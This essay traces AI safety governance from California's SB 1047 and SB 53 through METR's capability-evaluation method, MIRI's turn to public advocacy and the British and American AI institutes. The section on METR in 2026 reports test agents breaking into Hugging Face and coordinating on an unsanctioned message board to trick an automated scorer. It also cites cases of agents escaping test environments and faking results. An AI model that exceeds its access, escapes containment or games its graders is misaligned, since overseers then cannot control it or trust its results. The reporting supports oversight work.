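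Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, were more forgiving of Anthropic in a letter that August. They disagreed with some of its changes but preferred its conduct to that of OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Anthropic had explained its concerns, asked for specific changes, and then concluded that the bill was probably worth having.

In September, 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* put the number at around 120. The signers included Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. OpenAI,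 Google and Meta all opposed the bill. The signers were a small, self-selected group, but many had direct experience building these models.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom said the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used for high-risk decisions. He did agree that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

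Newsom seems to have been undecided until quite late. Earlier that month, he told the Los Angeles Times that the fate of such a bill depended on how persuasive the last caller was (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*).

Senator Scott Wiener replied that Governor Newsom was complaining that the bill did both too little and too much. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the text.

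Alexander doubted that anyone really opposed the bill because it exempted small models, since its critics had demanded protection for small developers. He also thought regulating how people used AI would do little to prevent terrorism, because terrorists who modified an open model would ignore California's rules. He suspected that Newsom was returning favors to wealthy political allies, but his evidence was circumstantial.

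Newsom's point about small models had some merit. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, apart from adjustments for inflation. If someone had found a way to train a dangerous model for $50 million, the agency could not have brought it under the bill. But that was a reason to add cheap, dangerous models to the bill, not to leave expensive ones unregulated.

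### What survived in SB 53

The two camps met informally at The Curve that November. UC Berkeley also had a formal role in the state's next attempt at a law through Jennifer Chayes, dean of its College of Computing, Data Science, and Society, who co-led a working group that Newsom set up after the veto. Her co-leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report favored more openness about safety practices and a system for reporting incidents but did not endorse a particular bill.

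Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The main differences were:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
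| Safety plan | Publish and follow one that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow one, with no set standard |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Ability to shut down models | Required | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
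| Maximum fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| CalCompute | A plan, if funded | A plan, if funded |

SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a company's precautions weren't good enough, whereas SB 53 lets companies set their own precautions, though they can be penalized for misleading the public about them or failing to follow them. Senator Scott Wiener's office says in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. This removed most of the legal risk that opponents of SB 1047 thought would stop companies from publishing their models' weights.

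SB 53 added some reporting requirements. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

But SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, so Newsom's complaint about small models applied equally to the law he signed. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits, ban on risky releases and standard of reasonable care. That suggests the burden on large companies mattered more to the outcome than that complaint did.

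Russell urged Newsom to sign SB 53, repeating the 2024 letter's line that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also welcomed the bill in a personal capacity. Anthropic backed it too, this time without a public fight over amendments.

By September 2026, Wiener thought the new state laws were not enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), he and four legislators from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree among themselves to limit the pace of development in ways outsiders could verify. They still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Two years earlier, Wiener had warned after Newsom's veto that voluntary industry commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

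## How did Berkeley compare with London and Washington as evaluation and governance work grew?

SB 1047 would have required companies to judge, before releasing a model, whether it could help cause a catastrophe. The methods for judging this were new in 2024, and METR was developing some of them in Berkeley. Britain and the United States were hiring people for similar work at their new AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.

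In Berkeley, METR's evaluations became more important and MIRI turned from research to public persuasion. But most people who came to the city to train were still learning technical research, and about half the talks at the MATS symposium that March involved interpretability.

### How METR tests a model

A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous, or can work without human help. In March 2024, METR (2024) published an example procedure that a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars. It was meant to catch models that could carry out a harmful project from start to finish, including for someone who had stolen them. It would not catch a model that could only give a terrorist good advice about making a pathogen, and METR thought that risk needed separate tests.

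Evaluators begin by choosing tasks. METR's tasks ranged from coding questions that a person can answer in two minutes to a month-long job of finding a weakness in a network, writing a program to exploit it, and taking control of the computers.

They then need to know how long each task takes a skilled person. For its more recent measurements, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as fast as they could. It averages the times of those who succeed. These people are new to the project, so they probably take longer than someone who already knew it. Leaving out the failures has the opposite effect, because a task that defeats most people can look short if the few who finish it are quick.

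Next, the evaluators try to get the best performance they can from the model. They give it tools and software for working through many steps, and adjust its instructions or train it further on a set of practice tasks. METR's standard was that another team shouldn't be able to improve the results quickly and predictably. The model then attempts a separate set of tasks, with a computing budget at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do them. Someone reads the failed attempts to make sure software bugs didn't cause them.

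To score the results, METR sorted the tasks into seven levels by length. The lowest level covered tasks of one to four minutes, and each later level covered tasks four times as long as those in the level before. METR then added up the model's average success rate at each level to get a total, L, and calculated the model's "time horizon" in hours as 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model completes all the tasks at the lowest level, 94% at the next, then 80%, 50% and 10%, and none at the top two levels. These rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. In another example, the model has a horizon of 2.8 hours, but it fails 30% of the tasks that take several minutes and completes 20% of the month-long ones. A single score can hide the fact that a model occasionally succeeds at a very dangerous task.

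The last step is to judge risk from the score. A company has to choose how much risk it will accept, estimate how likely a model with that score is to cause a catastrophe, and leave a margin for later improvements to the model. METR did not think it could yet defend a full set of thresholds, so it offered only a very cautious one. If the horizon was under an hour, METR judged that using the model, or building a version with up to four times the effective computing power, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

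METR thought that if a model scored higher, the right response would often be to pause and build better tests. It also saw a risk that a company under pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wanted.

### METR in 2026

METR has since changed how it calculates the horizon. It now fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks include some from RE-Bench, a set METR published in November 2024.

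The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the tasks to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new evaluations. Its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot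 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

METR had also gone from testing models to investigating the companies that build them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior, and three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

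They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI had limited the investigation to the events of July 7 to 13, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR later called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It had documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

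Anthropic went further that October and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders still had to take much of the result on trust.

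### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI made the sharpest change of any established Berkeley group, and it had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on the alignment problem.

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted the major powers to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.

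Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had concluded by the end of 2020 that its latest research push had largely failed. The public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and at a Senate forum that year Bourgon heard the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, ask guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but considered every other plan worse.

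One MIRI staff member disagreed in a note attached to the announcement. They thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and AI companies would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. They also wanted MIRI to help work out how regulators could use measurements of AI systems, which would have brought it closer to METR's work.

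MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, set out the new approach that May. MIRI would speak bluntly and avoid ordinary political bargaining, because she thought compromise would make any law ineffective. It would not organize protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, both of which others were already doing.

The new work was still small. MIRI began 2024 with two people in communications and spent much of the year hiring for that team and for a new one studying technical questions in governance. In December, MIRI (2024) reported that it expected to spend $5.6 million that year and had $16 million in reserve. It didn't know how many of the donors to its alignment research would also support a campaign to stop AI development.

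### Three cities

There is no reliable count of AI safety staff by city for 2024. MATS's estimate for the whole field isn't broken down by city and leaves out people in policy. It is easier to compare what each city offered:

| | Berkeley | London | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | None nearby | Ministers and the UK AI Safety Institute | Congress, federal agencies and the US AI Safety Institute |
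| AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco | Google DeepMind's headquarters, and offices of OpenAI and Anthropic | Mainly policy staff |
| Training | MATS and Astra | The MATS extension | Policy fellowships |
| Workplaces | Constellation, FAR.Labs and Lighthaven | London Initiative for Safe AI | Government offices and think tanks |

London came closest to having evaluation and governance work in one place. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and recruited experienced people from AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, who came to lead research, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Some Astra fellows from Berkeley joined later. The institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which MATS scholars increasingly used.

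The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) served a similar purpose to FAR.Labs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gave talks there. LISA was also the main site of the four-month MATS extension, which let scholars continue projects they had started in Berkeley.

The MATS extension supported 36 scholars from April to July 2024, up from 26 in the previous round. Of these, 45% worked in London, a smaller share than MATS had first reported, and 45% worked remotely. Visas were one reason for choosing London, because Britain let foreigners do independent research for up to six months, while visitors to the United States could usually stay for three. Even some scholars who lived in the United States preferred working remotely to working in Berkeley.

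About three-quarters of the MATS scholars published a paper, a blog post or code. MATS gave two figures for how many had a paper accepted: 57% of the whole cohort, or 57% of those who had published, which is about 43% of the cohort.

Five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 scholars who replied to a follow-up were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. MATS found no clear case of a scholar getting the job they had aimed for at a leading AI company. It didn't separate the results by city, so it's unclear whether scholars did better in London. The results do show that people in the two cities worked together, on projects that began in Berkeley and were finished with help from London.

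Britain also lost an important center in 2024, when Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on April 16. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005, and its researchers had helped make the risk of human extinction an academic subject. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising money since 2020. Within days of the closure, Oliver Habryka asked on LessWrong whether people wanted an "FHI of the West", a successor that Lightcone would run. It would have given Berkeley the kind of broad, speculative research center that Oxford no longer wanted, but Lightcone was short of money and did not open it that year.

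Washington's strength was access to national policymakers. The Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, placed people with technical knowledge in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, while TechCongress placed them with members and committees of Congress. Both programs trained people to advise officials, whereas MATS and Astra mostly trained them to do research.

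The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which has its main campus in the Maryland suburbs of Washington. In April 2024 the government put Paul Christiano, one of Berkeley's best-known researchers, in charge of the institute's technical work as its head of AI safety. Christiano had founded ARC in Berkeley, where METR began as a team. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

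### Was it an advantage to be in Berkeley?

In May 2024, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the UK institute would open an office in San Francisco. She wanted its staff to be near the headquarters of the big AI companies and to recruit local talent. The institute was already in London, as was Google DeepMind, but her government saw advantages in the Bay Area that London lacked. The US institute also held the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco that November, rather than in Washington.

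Donelan's argument is about the whole Bay Area, and more of the companies were in San Francisco than in Berkeley. Berkeley's particular advantage was that researchers could meet easily, as they did in the collaboration that led to *AI 2027*. London had fewer shared venues, though scholars there could visit Google DeepMind's offices and pitch projects to the company's safety researchers.

Bourgon's account of 2023 is evidence for the other side. MIRI had worked on AI risk for about 20 years, yet Bourgon wrote that it wouldn't have predicted how much interest he found in the Senate. People who had spent more time with congressional staff might have noticed earlier that the staff were willing to listen. MIRI did some work in Washington in 2024, a member of its communications team told a forum user, but its charity status limited how much it could do.

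Duleba thought the community had kept too much to itself. She wrote that many people who had known about the danger for years had stayed silent or talked only to other insiders, and she asked them to start by talking to their friends and families. Ben Pace had made a similar complaint about the Lightcone Offices, where strangers rarely started projects together. Berkeley's researchers found it easy to collaborate because they were a close group, but this could also make it harder for them to notice what outsiders thought.

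Distance from government mattered less for METR than for MIRI. METR's evaluators needed access to models and the people who built them, and officials could use their results wherever the work was done. MIRI wanted to change politicians' minds, and Berkeley was a poor base for that. But MIRI had also chosen to avoid ordinary political bargaining, and an office near Congress would not have changed that choice. Berkeley was close enough to Sacramento for its residents to take part in the fight over SB 1047.

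### The institutes change their names

Both governments changed their institutes in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not to work on bias or free speech. The institute had already been studying many of these dangers, so the change was smaller than the new name implied. It also kept funding alignment research, and in July it announced a £15 million grant program with several partners.

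The American institute changed more. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month and later joined Anthropic. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it was also supposed to help American companies compete and to oppose foreign rules it considered burdensome.

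This strengthened London relative to Washington. London still had a government institute that openly funded alignment research, while Washington's institute had a narrower purpose and had lost its first director. Washington was still the place to influence federal law, but a researcher who moved there for a government job now had to consider how much the job might change after an election.

Berkeley had no government institute of its own to lose, and METR, which was based there, could work with several governments at once. By December 2026, METR was a partner of the British institute, belonged to NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, and was helping the European AI Office with technical work.
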